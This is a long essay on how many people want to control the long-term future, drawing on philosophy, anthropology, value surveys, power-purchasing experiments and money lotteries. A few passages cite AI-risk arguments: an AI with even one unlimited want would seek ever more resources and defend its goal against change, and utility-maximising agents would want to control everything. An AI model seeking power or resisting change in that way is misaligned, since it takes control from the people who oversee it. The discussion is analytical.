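# How many people want to control the long-term future

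## What it means to want control of the long-term future

The long-term future is the course of civilisation over many centuries or longer. Philosophers and other researchers study how long civilisation might last, how well it could go and who will decide its direction. Who decides depends partly on human motives. At most one person can succeed in making their own will govern everything for ever, however many want to, but a great many people can get what they want if hardly anyone seeks such control and most want a good life for themselves and those close to them.

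A totalising desire is a wish for one's own will or ideal to govern all of civilisation indefinitely, and no amount of control would satisfy it. The claim that such desires are rare rests on the view that people ordinarily want things like promotion, a house, respect, safety for their children, and perhaps some influence in their town or trade. Most of these wants are local, end when the person dies, and can largely be met with modest resources.

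The nearest published statement of the claim is in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse on whether humanity will reach a very good future. They call "cosmic-scale values" "very unusual" today, and add that altruists are unusually likely to hold them. They use this as a premise in an argument about bargaining between moral views, and offer no survey or count to support it. They also expect this may change, because advanced AI could help people reason their way to such values and great wealth could shift spending towards the wants that fade most slowly.

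Very few people in history seem to have sought material wealth for the whole world, for the entire future or even for their own country, according to another passage in the essay. This is consistent with most people's concern stopping at family and friends, but wanting to enrich the world is different from wanting to rule it, and a conqueror may want to rule it without caring about anyone.

### Satiable, linear and discounted preferences

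MacAskill and Moorhouse call values "cosmic-scale" if they are linear in resources and do not discount the future. The terms "linear" and "discount" come from economics.

A satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources or control can fully or almost fully satisfy. The standard example is the desire for air. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, then stop thinking about oxygen once there. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, contrasts this example with the desire for wealth, pleasant experiences or acclaim from peers, which fades more slowly.

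Someone has a linear preference if twice the resources are always twice as good to them, so that no amount is enough. Altruists often have linear preferences. For example, someone who wants as many people as possible to live happily will think two happy planets are twice as good as one. Selfish people can have them too. Forethought's examples are someone who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, someone who collects galaxies for their own sake, and someone who wants ever more shrines to his own image although he knows they benefit nobody.

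Many wants lie somewhere between the two. A second house adds less to most people's lives than the first, and a tenth adds less still. Someone might well accept a tenth house if it were free, but that would not make their preference for houses linear.

Discounting the future means giving an event less weight because it happens later. Suppose a person halves an event's weight for each generation that separates him from it. What happens to his grandchildren then counts a quarter as much as what happens to him, and events ten generations away count about a thousandth as much. He can have many strong desires and still care almost nothing about what happens in the year 3000.

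The philosophy paper *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* starts from empirical evidence that people have several biases about time, including near-bias, the tendency to care more about what is close in time than about what is distant. But the harms that researchers usually link to near-bias, such as poor health and poor finances later on, fall within a single life. A person who cannot save for retirement might still have firm views about the fate of a religion or a nation in a thousand years.

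A footnote in *Better Futures*, Forethought's collected edition of the series that includes the essay, describes an outlook far removed from cosmic-scale values, in which things are about as good as they can get if a person and his friends and family live well and the future is not terrible. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that most people today probably don't rank possible futures consistently enough to express the ranking in numbers. If so, a totalising desire could be rare both because some people would be content with little and because others have never formed a view. Nobody can safely predict what the second group would want if they did form one.

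### Arguments that the desire is common

Not everyone accepts that human wants are modest. *Can the AI be satisfied* argues that a mixture of satiable and insatiable preferences is insatiable overall. Even if a small income would meet most of a person's wants, a single unlimited want would give them a use for everything left over. The argument is about machines, but it uses human examples: most people who saw an easy way to become vastly richer would take it, and most decent people would go on improving the world for a long time if doing so stayed easy and pleasant.

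The same page extends the argument to goals that look small. An AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could use any amount of energy to become more certain that the car was red, and still more to defend it from anyone who might repaint it.

The logic is hard to fault for an agent that acts on every preference, however faint, but people mostly do not act this way. A person could always be slightly surer of having air to breathe, yet, as *If Anyone Builds It* itself points out, people do not keep stockpiling oxygen canisters. The example of improving the world also does not show a totalising desire, since a person can want to do unlimited good without wanting to overrule anyone.

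A related argument uses the idea of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* grants that an agent which always maximises such a score will, for many scoring rules, soon take an interest in controlling "literally everything", because anything that affects the outcome is worth controlling. The exceptions it names are agents whose wants are easily satisfied and agents who care only about the near future. If few people want to control the long-term future, these exceptions describe most people. The disagreement is therefore more about how many people have unlimited wants than about how such wants lead to a wish for control.

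*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* states that "All consequentialists want to take over!" Consequentialists judge actions by their results alone, so they have a reason to seek power if they expect to use it better than others would. But their desire for power is instrumental. They want it as a means to certain results, and would have no further use for it if those results came about without them. Someone with an intrinsic desire for power wants to determine what happens to others for its own sake. The claim also doesn't establish how many people are consequentialists, and few people judge every action by results alone.

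### Four conditions and five cases

The definition of a totalising desire contains four conditions, and a desire has to meet all of them.

- Scope: the wish covers all of civilisation, and a country, a market or a church would be too small.
- Duration: the wish has no end date, and in particular does not lapse when the person dies.
- Insatiability: at every level of control the person would want more, whether that means more territory, finer control over detail or greater certainty of keeping what he has.
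- Exclusivity: where other people want something different, the person wants his own will or ideal to prevail, whether or not they ever come to agree.

Cosmic-scale values in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense involve duration and insatiability, but they do not require exclusivity. The collector of galaxies wants property and might be happy to buy it from willing sellers. Totalising desires should therefore be even rarer than cosmic-scale values. The comparison is imperfect, because an emperor might want every province yet enjoy each one a little less than the one before, which would make his desire insatiable but not linear.

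The conditions also distinguish a totalising desire from the wish for a legacy or for status. Someone who endows a library in his own name wants to be remembered for a long time, but he leaves its readers to think what they like. The desire of the man who owns the ever-multiplying shrines has no limit and perhaps no end date, but he does not govern anyone.

Five cases show how the conditions work together.

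| Case | Scope | Duration | Insatiability | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government who wants a second term | No | No | No | In part |
| Founder who wants a monopoly | No | Possibly | Possibly | Within one market |
| Missionary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if willing to compel |
| Philanthropist who wants to prevent human extinction | Yes | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Would-be world emperor | Yes | Only if the rule is to outlast him | Possibly | Yes |

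An elected head of government wants to prevail over rivals, but only in one country, for a fixed number of years, and under laws that let the rivals try again. A leader who abolishes elections comes closer to exclusive and lasting control, though still only over one country.

The founder may want to keep the monopoly forever and may never be satisfied with the profits, but she only wants to control the supply of a product. She has no interest in her customers' religion, their family life or the government of their great-grandchildren unless they affect sales.

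The missionary is the hardest case to classify. He wants everyone in every generation to accept one faith, and would not be satisfied with half of humanity. If he would leave alone anyone who refuses, he hopes for agreement and does not seek to overrule anyone. If he would use force on those who refuse, he meets all four conditions, even though he does not want personal power.

The philanthropist's aim is as broad and long-lasting as his. She may never finish either, because some risk of extinction will always remain. But she wants there to be people in the future, and she can let them decide how to live. Her desire would become one for control if she came to think that only one kind of society was worth preserving and that later generations must have no choice about it.

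A man who wants to rule the whole world meets all four conditions only if he also wants his rule, or his programme, to continue without end and is never content that it is secure. If he wants to rule until he dies and does not care what follows, he does not want control of the long-term future. The same is true if he would stop and enjoy himself once he had subdued every country.

### Wanting, willingness, attempt and means

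People may want to direct the long-term future without being willing to give up anything for it, just as many would like to speak another language but never study one. A survey will count these people together with those who would act on the wish unless it also asks what they would give up. The sacrifice may be moral as well as material. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on their drive to cooperate and to respect property, law and freedom than on their long-term goals. On that view, a population could contain many people whose goals would justify seizing power in their own eyes, but very few who would do it.

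People willing to seek control of the long-term future may also decide not to try, because they would fail. Forethought imagines a person who holds a billionth of all the power in the world and, through a lifetime of successful effort, multiplies it a hundredfold, which leaves him with one ten-millionth. Someone in that position might behave just like his neighbours even if he had a fully formed totalising desire.

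So far, nobody has had the means to control the long-term future. In "Persistent Path-Dependence", an essay in the *Better Futures* collection, MacAskill gives three reasons: people die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and they cannot build institutions that will reliably pursue their goals after their death. He thinks future technology could remove all three limits, and imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind and staff the government with the copies.

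The four stages need separate treatment because evidence about one can mislead us about another. No past empire has lasted, which shows that emperors lacked the means to make their rule permanent, but not how many of them wanted to. Similarly, few people have tried to conquer the world, but we can infer little from this about how many would have liked to try. We can also overestimate the number. A ruler who invades a neighbour may want safety, revenue or popularity at home, so treating every war as evidence of a desire for total control would produce far too high a count.

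### What "rare" means

The prevalence of a trait is the share of a given population that has it, based on a stated cut-off for what counts as having it. Calling a desire rare has no definite meaning unless both the population and the cut-off are specified.

Even one person in a million is around 8,000 people in today's world, according to a footnote in Forethought's collection. One in a thousand would be about eight million. Whether 8,000 people matter depends on who they are, and MacAskill and Moorhouse weight each person by their power when they ask what share of people might aim at the good.

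The world has about 200 heads of government. If they were a random sample of humanity, and one person in a million had a totalising desire, the chance that at least one of them had it would be about 1 in 5,000. They are not a random sample, because people who seek office differ from people who don't, and those who win it differ from other candidates. Researchers call this a selection effect. If the desire were a thousand times more common among heads of government than among everyone else, the chance that at least one of them had it would be nearly one in five. The desire could therefore be extremely rare among people in general and still be a real possibility in the group with the most power to act on it.

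The count also depends on how strong a wish to prevail over others must be to qualify. Many people find the idea of ruling the world attractive for a moment, but far fewer would sacrifice their comfort, friendships and safety for it.

### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test for the desire for control directly by asking a representative sample of people whether they would prefer a future in which their own will or ideal governed everyone indefinitely or an attractive alternative, such as a long, comfortable life with a fair say in common affairs. They could also ask what people would give up to get the future they preferred. To distinguish people who want control from those who want its results, researchers could then offer the same results without putting them in charge.

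No published survey appears to do all this, and in one that did, false cases could far outnumber true ones if the desire is rare. If one person in a million had the desire, a sample of ten million would include about ten of them. If one respondent in a thousand appeared to have it because they answered carelessly or as a joke, there would also be about 10,000 false cases. People who had the desire might also prefer not to say so. Surveys of the usual size can show whether a trait belongs to half the population or a twentieth of it, but not whether it belongs to one person in ten thousand or one in a million.

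The available evidence tests only parts of this desire, such as how far ahead it extends. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, says that, apart from climate change and nuclear waste, we essentially never think about how our actions might affect civilisation hundreds or thousands of years from now. The paper argues for changing this habit, and its claim is a general impression of political discussion. The claim is a reasonable sign that few people have plans for the year 3000, though people may feel strongly about a neglected subject when somebody raises it.

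*Older people may place less moral value on the far future* reports a survey that asked respondents whether future people count equally, whether helping people now should come first, and how many future lives they would have to improve to match improving 1,000 present ones. The survey found a small correlation between age and the view that people now should come first, and no significant correlation between age and the view that future people count equally. These answers measure how much weight respondents give to people who will live later. They don't show whether respondents want to control those people's lives, since someone may have either attitude without the other.

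A totalising desire cannot be more common than the rarest of its four conditions in the same population, so data on each condition can give an upper limit. The true figure may be well below that limit, since a person can be insatiable about money, domineering at home and anxious about the distant future without wanting to govern it. The figure depends on how much the conditions overlap, so the separate rates cannot simply be multiplied. If one person in ten met each condition, the share meeting all four would be one in 10,000 if the conditions were independent, and one in ten if the same people met them all.

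## Wanting power over other people

Niccolò Machiavelli, writing in Florence in the early sixteenth century, held that in every city the great want to command and oppress the people, and the people do not want to be commanded or oppressed. In his *Discourses on Livy* he adds that a small part of the citizens wants freedom to command, while the rest want it to live in safety. If he is right, much of what looks like a desire for power is a desire for freedom from other people's power, and only a minority wants power over others for its own sake.

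Machiavelli thought that a person's disposition could change. He writes in the *Discourses* that men first try to avoid injury and then go on to injure others, so a person who at first wanted only safety may end up wanting to rule.

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes a similar conflict in societies without cities or nobles. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that small bands of foragers stay roughly equal because their members act together against anyone who tries to dominate them. They mock, ignore or shun a man who boasts or gives orders, and in extreme cases they kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates the few who would otherwise rule it.

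People would probably not keep up such customs if nobody ever tried to dominate others. A band contains a few dozen people, so if a would-be ruler appears in most bands about once a generation, roughly one person in a hundred must want to dominate their neighbours. But these would-be rulers want a larger share of the meat or the last word on where to camp, and their ambitions do not extend beyond a few dozen people or their own lifetimes.

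Machiavelli mostly divides citizens into groups with different wants, but Boehm thinks the same person can resent domination and still be ready to dominate. Someone who defends equality today might take charge if the others let him. On Boehm's view, the number of people who seek power depends heavily on opportunity, so researchers who count them where opportunities are few will miss many who would seek it if they had the chance.

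### What people say about power

Surveys of values suggest that the majority Machiavelli described exists well beyond Italian cities. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi, compared how people in many nations rated ten basic values as guiding principles in their lives. Benevolence, self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism generally came at the top, and power at or near the bottom. People in very different countries thus said they cared much more about running their own lives than about running other people's.

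A person who ranks power last of ten values may still want some of it. Schwartz also defines power to include wealth and social status as well as authority over people, so the rankings don't show how much people want to control others in particular.

People may also understate their wish for power because admitting it looks bad. A candidate for office will say that she wants to serve, even if she also wants power. Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared ranking partly by the needs of societies, which work better when their members value helping each other. But people who learn to value helping also learn which answer sounds best, and a survey cannot easily distinguish someone who doesn't want power from someone who has learned to hide wanting it.

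The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter tried to get round this problem by measuring the need for power through stories, since people who would never admit to liking power may still write about it often. They showed people pictures of ambiguous scenes, asked them to write a story about each, and scored the stories for characters who try to influence, control or impress others.

The scores rank people by the strength of their need for power, but they don't show how many people have it, because there is no natural cut-off. The scoring is also so broad that a teacher who wants to make a lasting impression on her pupils could score as highly as a bully.

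### Separating power from its benefits

Economists have also tested whether people will pay for power. The results can be hard to interpret because power usually brings other benefits. A manager's authority comes with a salary, status and some protection from other managers. She might also want authority to get a particular result, such as a raise for a colleague. Experimenters have to remove all these motives before they can attribute any remaining willingness to pay to an intrinsic desire for power.

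Pikulina and Tergiman (2017), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a "Power Game" and ran it with 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University. Two players each receive $12.30 unless the active player pays to set her partner's earnings, which can be any amount from nothing to $16.30. The price varied between rounds in steps of 25 cents, up to $2. In the tenth round, the active player instead received 25 cents if she chose to set her partner's earnings.

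Paying increases the player's own earnings only at the negative price, but she might pay because she wants her partner to have more money, or less. Pikulina and Tergiman therefore added a second part. Suppose a player pays $1 and gives her partner $16.30, which leaves her with $11.30. She later chooses between that same result and $12.30 for each of them. If she paid to make her partner better off, she should choose the same result again, so if she now prefers $12.30 each, she must have paid for the act of choosing.

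The players also had no reputation to gain. Nobody learned who had been the active player, and participants saw only their total earnings, which might have come from an unrelated lottery task. Players who did not pay still had to type a few characters, so that their neighbours could not guess their decision and so that they would be less likely to pay out of boredom.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let players decide how much power to buy. Her 193 participants were undergraduates at the University of Arizona, nearly two-thirds of them studying business subjects. Both players again started with $12.30, and the active player could spend up to $2 on power. The more the active player spent, the more they could change their partner's earnings.

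The exchange rate varied over 11 rounds. In the cheapest round, spending the full $2 let the player raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $8. In the most expensive, it let her change them by at most 50 cents either way. In three rounds she could only raise her partner's earnings, and in another three she could only lower them.

In this design, a player who wants her partner to have $2 more can buy exactly enough power to add $2. If she buys enough to add $4 but adds only $2, she has paid for options she did not use. Gidseg also ran a version in which players controlled their partner's "points", which had no value and appeared next to the partner's earnings at the end. Players who cared only about money should have spent nothing on them.

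In *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) made sure participants had no preference between two outcomes before asking them to pay for power. They recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Portugal, Poland and Mexico. Each participant made ten choices about money for two strangers. One option always gave both strangers 2,000 points. The other gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other a smaller or larger amount, which a computer adjusted until the participant had no preference between the two options.

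The participant then faced the same two options for two new strangers. She could make the choice herself or leave it to another person, the delegate. Making the choice herself cost or earned her up to 500 points, depending on the round. She had 2,000 points of her own, and 1,200 points were worth £1.

She had shown no preference between the options, so she had no reason to care which one the strangers received, and her own pay did not depend on the delegate's decision. A participant who paid to choose must therefore have valued choosing itself, if the computer had found her true point of indifference. Gomez-Martinez and Herz excluded the 286 people for whom it could not find one, which left 1,514.

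### How many people pay for power

The three games give quite different figures.

| Game | Participants | What they could buy | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Game | 288 students in Pennsylvania | The right to set one partner's earnings between $0 and $16.30 | −$0.25 to $2 | 36% valued power for itself |
| Game with adjustable power | 193 students in Arizona | A range within which to change one partner's earnings | Up to $2, as the player chose | 76% bought power in at least two of 11 rounds |
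| Choice for two strangers | 1,514 adults in six countries | The right to choose between two divisions of money | −42p to 42p | 41% would pay to choose, 40% were indifferent and 19% would pay to avoid it |

In the Power Game, 36% of the students valued power: 28% who showed no concern for their partner's earnings, and about 8% who did. Those who valued only power would give up more than a tenth of their possible earnings for it. About 47% of the students never gave up money in either part of the game, which is how people behave if they care only about their own pay.

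Much of the variation comes from the cut-offs. Pikulina and Tergiman changed prices in steps of 25 cents, so they could not detect a student who would have paid 10 cents. Gidseg's players could spend as little as five cents. Gomez-Martinez and Herz counted anyone whose estimated willingness to pay was above zero, and their smallest step was 10 points, worth less than a penny.

The 76% in Arizona also includes people who cared about the result. Gidseg sorted her players by behaviour, not motive. She classed the 24% who bought power once or never as selfish. The rest bought it more than once. She called 28% of players benevolent because they never used power to lower their partner's earnings, and 10% malevolent because they never used it to raise them. The largest group, at 37%, sometimes raised their partner's earnings and sometimes lowered them, and she called them capricious.

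However, she found that most of these purchases were hard to explain by the outcome alone. When players who had bought power were later offered $12.30 for each player instead of the outcome they had bought, they usually took the money. Benevolent players did so for about three-quarters or more of their purchases, and malevolent players for nearly all of theirs. On average, players left 24% of the range they had bought unused. Even in rounds where they could either raise or lower their partner's earnings, they left 13% unused.

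Some of this could be carelessness. A student who clicks at random will sometimes raise her partner's earnings and sometimes lower them, so she will seem to be capricious, to waste power, and to change her mind when she sees the same outcome again. Gidseg made players pass a quiz before each part and showed them the highest and lowest amounts they could choose. The unused power also didn't shrink in later rounds, as it should have if players had started out confused and learned from practice. These checks make misunderstanding less likely, but they don't rule out players who understood the rules and were passing the time.

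The stakes were also low. Gidseg paid each participant for one randomly drawn round out of 50, so a dollar spent on power cost two cents on average. Economists defend this method because a decision matters only if its round is drawn, in which case the dollar costs a full dollar. That is correct for people who think the decision through, but others may treat a one-in-fifty chance of losing a dollar as a small fee for making the game more interesting.

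The online experiment can be used to estimate how much of the result is error. If people were indifferent to choosing and only made mistakes, about as many should have appeared willing to pay for the choice as to pay to avoid it. Instead, 41.4% would pay for it and 18.8% would pay to avoid it. If everyone in the smaller group made a mistake, and the same number of people made the opposite one, then about 23% of participants have a real taste for power. The true figure may well be higher, because some people probably do dislike deciding what strangers receive.

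Gomez-Martinez and Herz repeated their analysis with just the 1,005 people whose choices in the first stage were perfectly consistent. The average willingness to pay fell slightly, from 49.9 points to 43.9.

Gidseg found hardly anyone who disliked power, which seems to conflict with the 19% in the online study who would pay to avoid it. But her players could avoid power for free by not buying it. She counted players as disliking power only if they refused it and later preferred an outcome it would have given them, and she acknowledges that this method must miss some people who dislike power.

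Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of participants therefore seem to have valued some power over others for its own sake. The students in Arizona and Pennsylvania are not representative of their countries or of humanity, and the online sample contains only people aged 55 or under who had signed up for studies. None of the samples came from the poorest countries. The average in Mexico was more than three times the average in the United States, so results from other places could differ considerably.

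### What people do with the power they buy

People who want power over others don't always want to harm them. Averaged over all rounds, Gidseg's benevolent players raised their partner's earnings by 89 cents and her capricious players by 40 cents. Only the malevolent players reduced them, by $1.11. Some of the most generous decisions came from the selfish players, who hardly ever wanted power. About a third of them bought it once, and all who did used it to help their partner, adding $2.65 on average.

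Capricious players spent the most, an average of 93 cents a round, while malevolent players spent 85 cents and benevolent players 56 cents. Gidseg infers that benevolent people could lose when competing for power requires giving something up, but adds that they might try harder outside the laboratory to keep worse people out of power. The same concern applies to elections, where people decide for themselves whether to run.

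In the Power Game, almost all the students who cared about their partner's earnings gave the maximum of $16.30 every time. Those who valued only power chose amounts across nearly the whole range. They had paid for the right to decide but seem to have had no settled view about which amount to choose.

This behaviour is very different from a totalising desire. People with such a desire want a particular outcome, or at least want their decisions to last. A student who gives one partner $4 and the next $15 has no plan that could continue after her death.

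The online study gives more reason for concern. People with a stronger taste for power put less weight on equality when they divided money between strangers. They viewed rule by the army, or by a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, more favourably and democracy less favourably. They also scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much someone approves of hierarchy between groups.

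The associations with political attitudes are small, and people who prefer a strong leader usually want someone else to be that leader. But the associations suggest that people who like deciding for others also tend to mind less when a ruler overrides objections. A person who wanted permanent control would need to tolerate this as well as want power.

Participants who would pay for power scored higher on the questionnaire version of McClelland's need for power, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Gomez-Martinez and Herz controlled for country, background and personality. They suggest that the questionnaire measures both liking power and liking what it brings, such as prestige. Researchers using the questionnaire would therefore count a different group of people as wanting power than researchers using the game.

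In the Arizona experiment, some players knew that their partner would see exactly what they had done, and others knew that the partner would learn only that somebody had influenced his earnings. Both groups bought the same amount of power and used it in the same way. This is some evidence that the desire for power is separate from the desire for status, though a player who receives power by a random draw has little to be proud of. Gidseg suggests that the status of a real position may come from having earned it.

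### Freedom from other people

Outside the laboratory, people rarely get power over others without also gaining control over their own lives. Pikulina and Tergiman give the example of a business owner. She has power over her employees because she decides what they earn, but she also determines her own income and is free from interference. If she refuses to sell the business, we can't tell which of these she values.

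Earlier experiments had the same problem. The economists Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening found that people in charge of a joint project often kept the right to decide even when handing it over would have earned both sides more money. They might have enjoyed deciding for their partner, or disliked depending on their partner for their own earnings.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) tried to separate these motives. They say a person has freedom when her own preferences determine what happens to her, and power when they determine what happens to someone else. She suffers interference when someone else's preferences determine what happens to her.

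In a test of these motives, 244 students in Cologne played a card game in pairs. One player in each pair could bid for the right to choose a card, and a higher bid made him more likely to get it. If he got it, he could choose the card that paid him most. Otherwise his partner chose the card that paid the partner most, which left the bidder with an even chance of a high or a low payment. Each bidder played 20 rounds, and his choice could affect his partner's earnings in only half of them.

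A cautious person will bid more than a gambler to avoid this uncertainty. Neri and Rommeswinkel therefore measured each student's attitude to risk with a set of lotteries and worked out what he would have bid if he cared only about money. Students bid more than that, on average by about a fifth of the difference between the best and the worst payment. Where those payments were 85 and 15 points, this comes to 14 points, or a little over one euro.

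Power over the partner does not seem to explain the extra amount. Bids did not differ significantly between rounds where the bidder's choice affected his partner and rounds where it did not. In another version of the game, a successful bidder automatically received the high payment instead of choosing a card. Winning protected him from his partner's decision but gave him no freedom or power. Students still bid, and in most rounds they bid more than students in the basic version, although the two groups started with different amounts of money.

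Neri and Rommeswinkel found that dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of bidders, depending on how they set up the analysis. They found only weak evidence that people liked power or freedom of choice for their own sake.

The result appears to contradict the three experiments in which people paid for power, but the Cologne game offered a rather unattractive kind of power. The bidder's own payment depended on the card he chose, and players picked the card that paid them most in over 98% of cases, so what happened to the partner was a side effect. In the Power Game, players could pick a partner's earnings from a wide range without any further effect on their own, which would have given a person who enjoys deciding for others much more to enjoy.

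Pikulina and Tergiman ran another version of the Power Game whose results support this explanation. Players could pay to have a computer set their partner's earnings at random, so they could affect their partner but not decide how. In this version, almost no players valued only power. People seem to want to decide what happens to others and to care little about merely affecting them.

The experiments' results are compatible. When their own income is at stake, most people mainly want to keep others from interfering with it, but when it is safe, a substantial minority will pay a little to decide exactly what someone else receives. Most real positions of authority offer both freedom from interference and power over others, so counting the people who seek promotion would greatly overstate how many want power over others for its own sake.

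*To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (2016), by the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about the desire for power in everyday life. It distinguished power as influence over others from power as autonomy, or control over one's own life, and found that gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for more power, while gaining influence did not.

If most people want power to gain autonomy, their desire can be satisfied. An employee who wants to be a manager because her own manager checks everything she does may lose interest once he leaves her alone. She would have no reason to want control over another department, let alone over people in other countries or centuries.

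Influence may have failed to reduce people's desire for power because they never wanted influence or, less reassuringly, because those who do want it always want more. Lammers and colleagues also found that people who experienced their power as influence did not desire power more strongly, which favours the view that most of them never wanted influence much. But an average over ordinary participants could easily hide a few people who wanted more influence each time they gained some.

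The wish for autonomy can also become a desire for power over others when a person thinks they threaten it. A king who only wants independence may decide that he needs to control a border province, and then the neighbour who could attack it. Machiavelli described this process in his remark about men who go from avoiding injury to inflicting it. The king wants power only as a means to independence, but his subjects and neighbours may suffer as much as if he enjoyed ruling them.

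### From one partner to all of civilisation

A mild desire for power over others is common, at least among the people in these experiments. This doesn't show that they would like to control a country, let alone the long-term future, because the players made decisions about one or two people, on one occasion, and nothing they did could affect anyone's later life. None of the four experiments varied how many people a player controlled or for how long.

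Participants in the online study who valued the right to choose for two strangers would pay about 14 pence for it on average, or 7 pence per stranger. This result is equally consistent with a linear preference and a satiable one. If their preference were linear in the number of people, they would pay more than £500 million, if they had it, to make the same choice for all eight billion people alive. If it were satiable, 14 pence might be close to the most they would ever pay.

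Even the capricious players in Arizona wanted only some power. On average, they spent less than half of the $2 available to them, although each extra dollar would have given them more options. Players bought more power when it was cheaper, so a person who could get far more control for almost nothing might well take it. These results don't show what people would want if control came within reach, and holding power may change how much a person values it.

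How much people value power also seems to depend on who the other party is. In one version of the Power Game, each player set the earnings of a charity instead of those of another student. The range of choices was the same, but very few players paid for power alone, and the amounts they would pay fell sharply. Pikulina and Tergiman suggest that the distance between the person who decides and the other party affects how much the power is worth.

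People who will live centuries from now are much more distant than a fellow student in the same room. If the taste for power fades with distance, few people will have a taste for power over the long-term future. But the result with the charity might not show that it fades, because players may have felt it was wrong to use a good cause for their own enjoyment. An experiment with human partners who live elsewhere, or who are not yet born, would be a better test.

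In Gidseg's results, benevolent players bought as much power over worthless points as over money, so a taste for power does not always depend on having a real effect on someone. Malevolent and capricious players bought less power over points than over money if they had started with the money game, but not if they had started with points. Players who pay to change a meaningless number may be enjoying the game more than the power. If so, even the modest shares in these experiments overstate how many people want to control others.

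Gomez-Martinez and Herz expect people to value power more in ordinary life than their figures suggest, because they removed every benefit that normally comes with power and looked only at one narrow form of it. This is plausible for a manager or a parent, who can see the effects of a decision and may enjoy them for years. It is much less clear for control over the distant future, since the person who has it will never meet the people it affects or see what happens to them.

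The experiments also leave out people who could have a totalising desire without liking power for its own sake. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Gomez-Martinez and Herz quote, pointed out that such a person seeks power to carry out a programme he already has, whereas someone who wants power as an end will adopt whatever programme is most likely to get him into office.

A missionary who would force everyone to accept one faith might not care about deciding how much money two strangers receive, and would then count among the 40% who were indifferent. The share of people who want to control the long-term future could therefore be larger than the share who like power for its own sake, because some people may want that control only for the sake of an ideal.

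## Wanting without limit

Players in the experiments on power paid only pennies for it, so we cannot tell from their choices whether their desire for power has a limit. Researchers know more about the limits of people's desire for money and status.

Economics textbooks commonly teach that everyone has unlimited wants. The psychologist Paul Bain complains in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that they offer either no evidence for this or only anecdotes, such as one about a man who buys a car and is assumed to want a better one soon. If the textbooks were right, everyone would meet the insatiability condition, so if totalising desires were rare, it would have to be for other reasons.

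### How much money people want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, surveyed 7,860 people on six continents. They asked participants to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it from the prizes of eight imaginary lotteries. The prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times larger than the last. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

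All eight lotteries offered the same chance of winning. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that without a lottery, people might have thought about what they would have to do for the money, such as work long hours, make risky investments or break the law. In the lottery, a larger prize required no extra work or risk, so anyone who always wants more money should choose $100 billion.

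In every country only a minority did so, ranging from 8% to 39%, and the share across the whole study was under a quarter. In 86% of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Reynolds (2022) reports in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth* that answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million, very few people chose $1 billion, and many chose $100 billion. Most people seem to have estimated the cost of a life they imagined, while a minority asked for as much as they could get.

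Someone who chooses $10 million over $100 billion turns down $99.99 billion that he could have given away. If he thinks a vast fortune would spoil his life, his desire for money has a limit. But he may only think it would look greedy to ask for more, or he may have taken the question to be about what he needs.

Choosing the top prize doesn't show that someone has a linear preference either, because the extra money is free. If everyone answered truthfully, the share of people with a linear preference that money can help satisfy is at most the share who chose the top prize, and probably much smaller.

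Answers about imaginary lotteries are also unreliable. A person who has never had $10 million can only guess whether he would want more. Some people will have asked for less than they would really take, because they had nothing to lose by being modest. Others will have picked the largest number for fun. A person choosing at random would pick the top prize one time in eight (12.5%), so careless answers could account for much of the result in countries where few people chose it, but they could not account for 39%, or for so many more people choosing $100 billion than $1 billion.

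The share of people who chose the top prize varied widely between countries. In the first of two rounds, 32% of Americans and 8% of Chinese participants chose it. In the second, Indonesia had the highest share, at 39%, and Russia the lowest, at 11%. Bain and Bongiorno used 42 samples averaging fewer than 200 people each, so the figure for any one country could be wrong by several percentage points.

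People in rich countries were no more likely than people in poor ones to choose the top prize. It was more popular in countries where people accept inequality more readily and put the group before the individual. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* acknowledges that China is an exception, because it has both features but few people there had unlimited wants.

Younger people and city dwellers chose the top prize more often, while gender, education and social class made little difference. Those who chose it also cared more about power, success and independence. If insatiable people also tend to want power, more people will meet all four conditions of a totalising desire than if the two traits were unrelated. However, some of this association may arise because Schwartz's surveys of values include wealth in their definition of power.

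People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use the money to address social problems, but most would still have spent it on themselves. Their answers about values showed no greater concern for other people's welfare. Those who had a cause in mind may still have wanted only a limited amount. Someone who wants $100 billion to eradicate malaria would not need another $100 billion once the disease was gone.

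The lottery also measures only how much money people want. A missionary with modest tastes might choose the $1 million prize and still want every person on Earth to share his faith. The figures therefore give an upper limit for totalising desires only if people who want unlimited control would see money as a way to get it.

### An older survey of wants

Some economists responded to the lottery study by citing Richard Easterlin's analysis of a large American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Respondents said which of ten goods, including a holiday home, a second car and nice clothes, they wanted and which they already had. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, whatever their income, because new wants replaced those they had satisfied.

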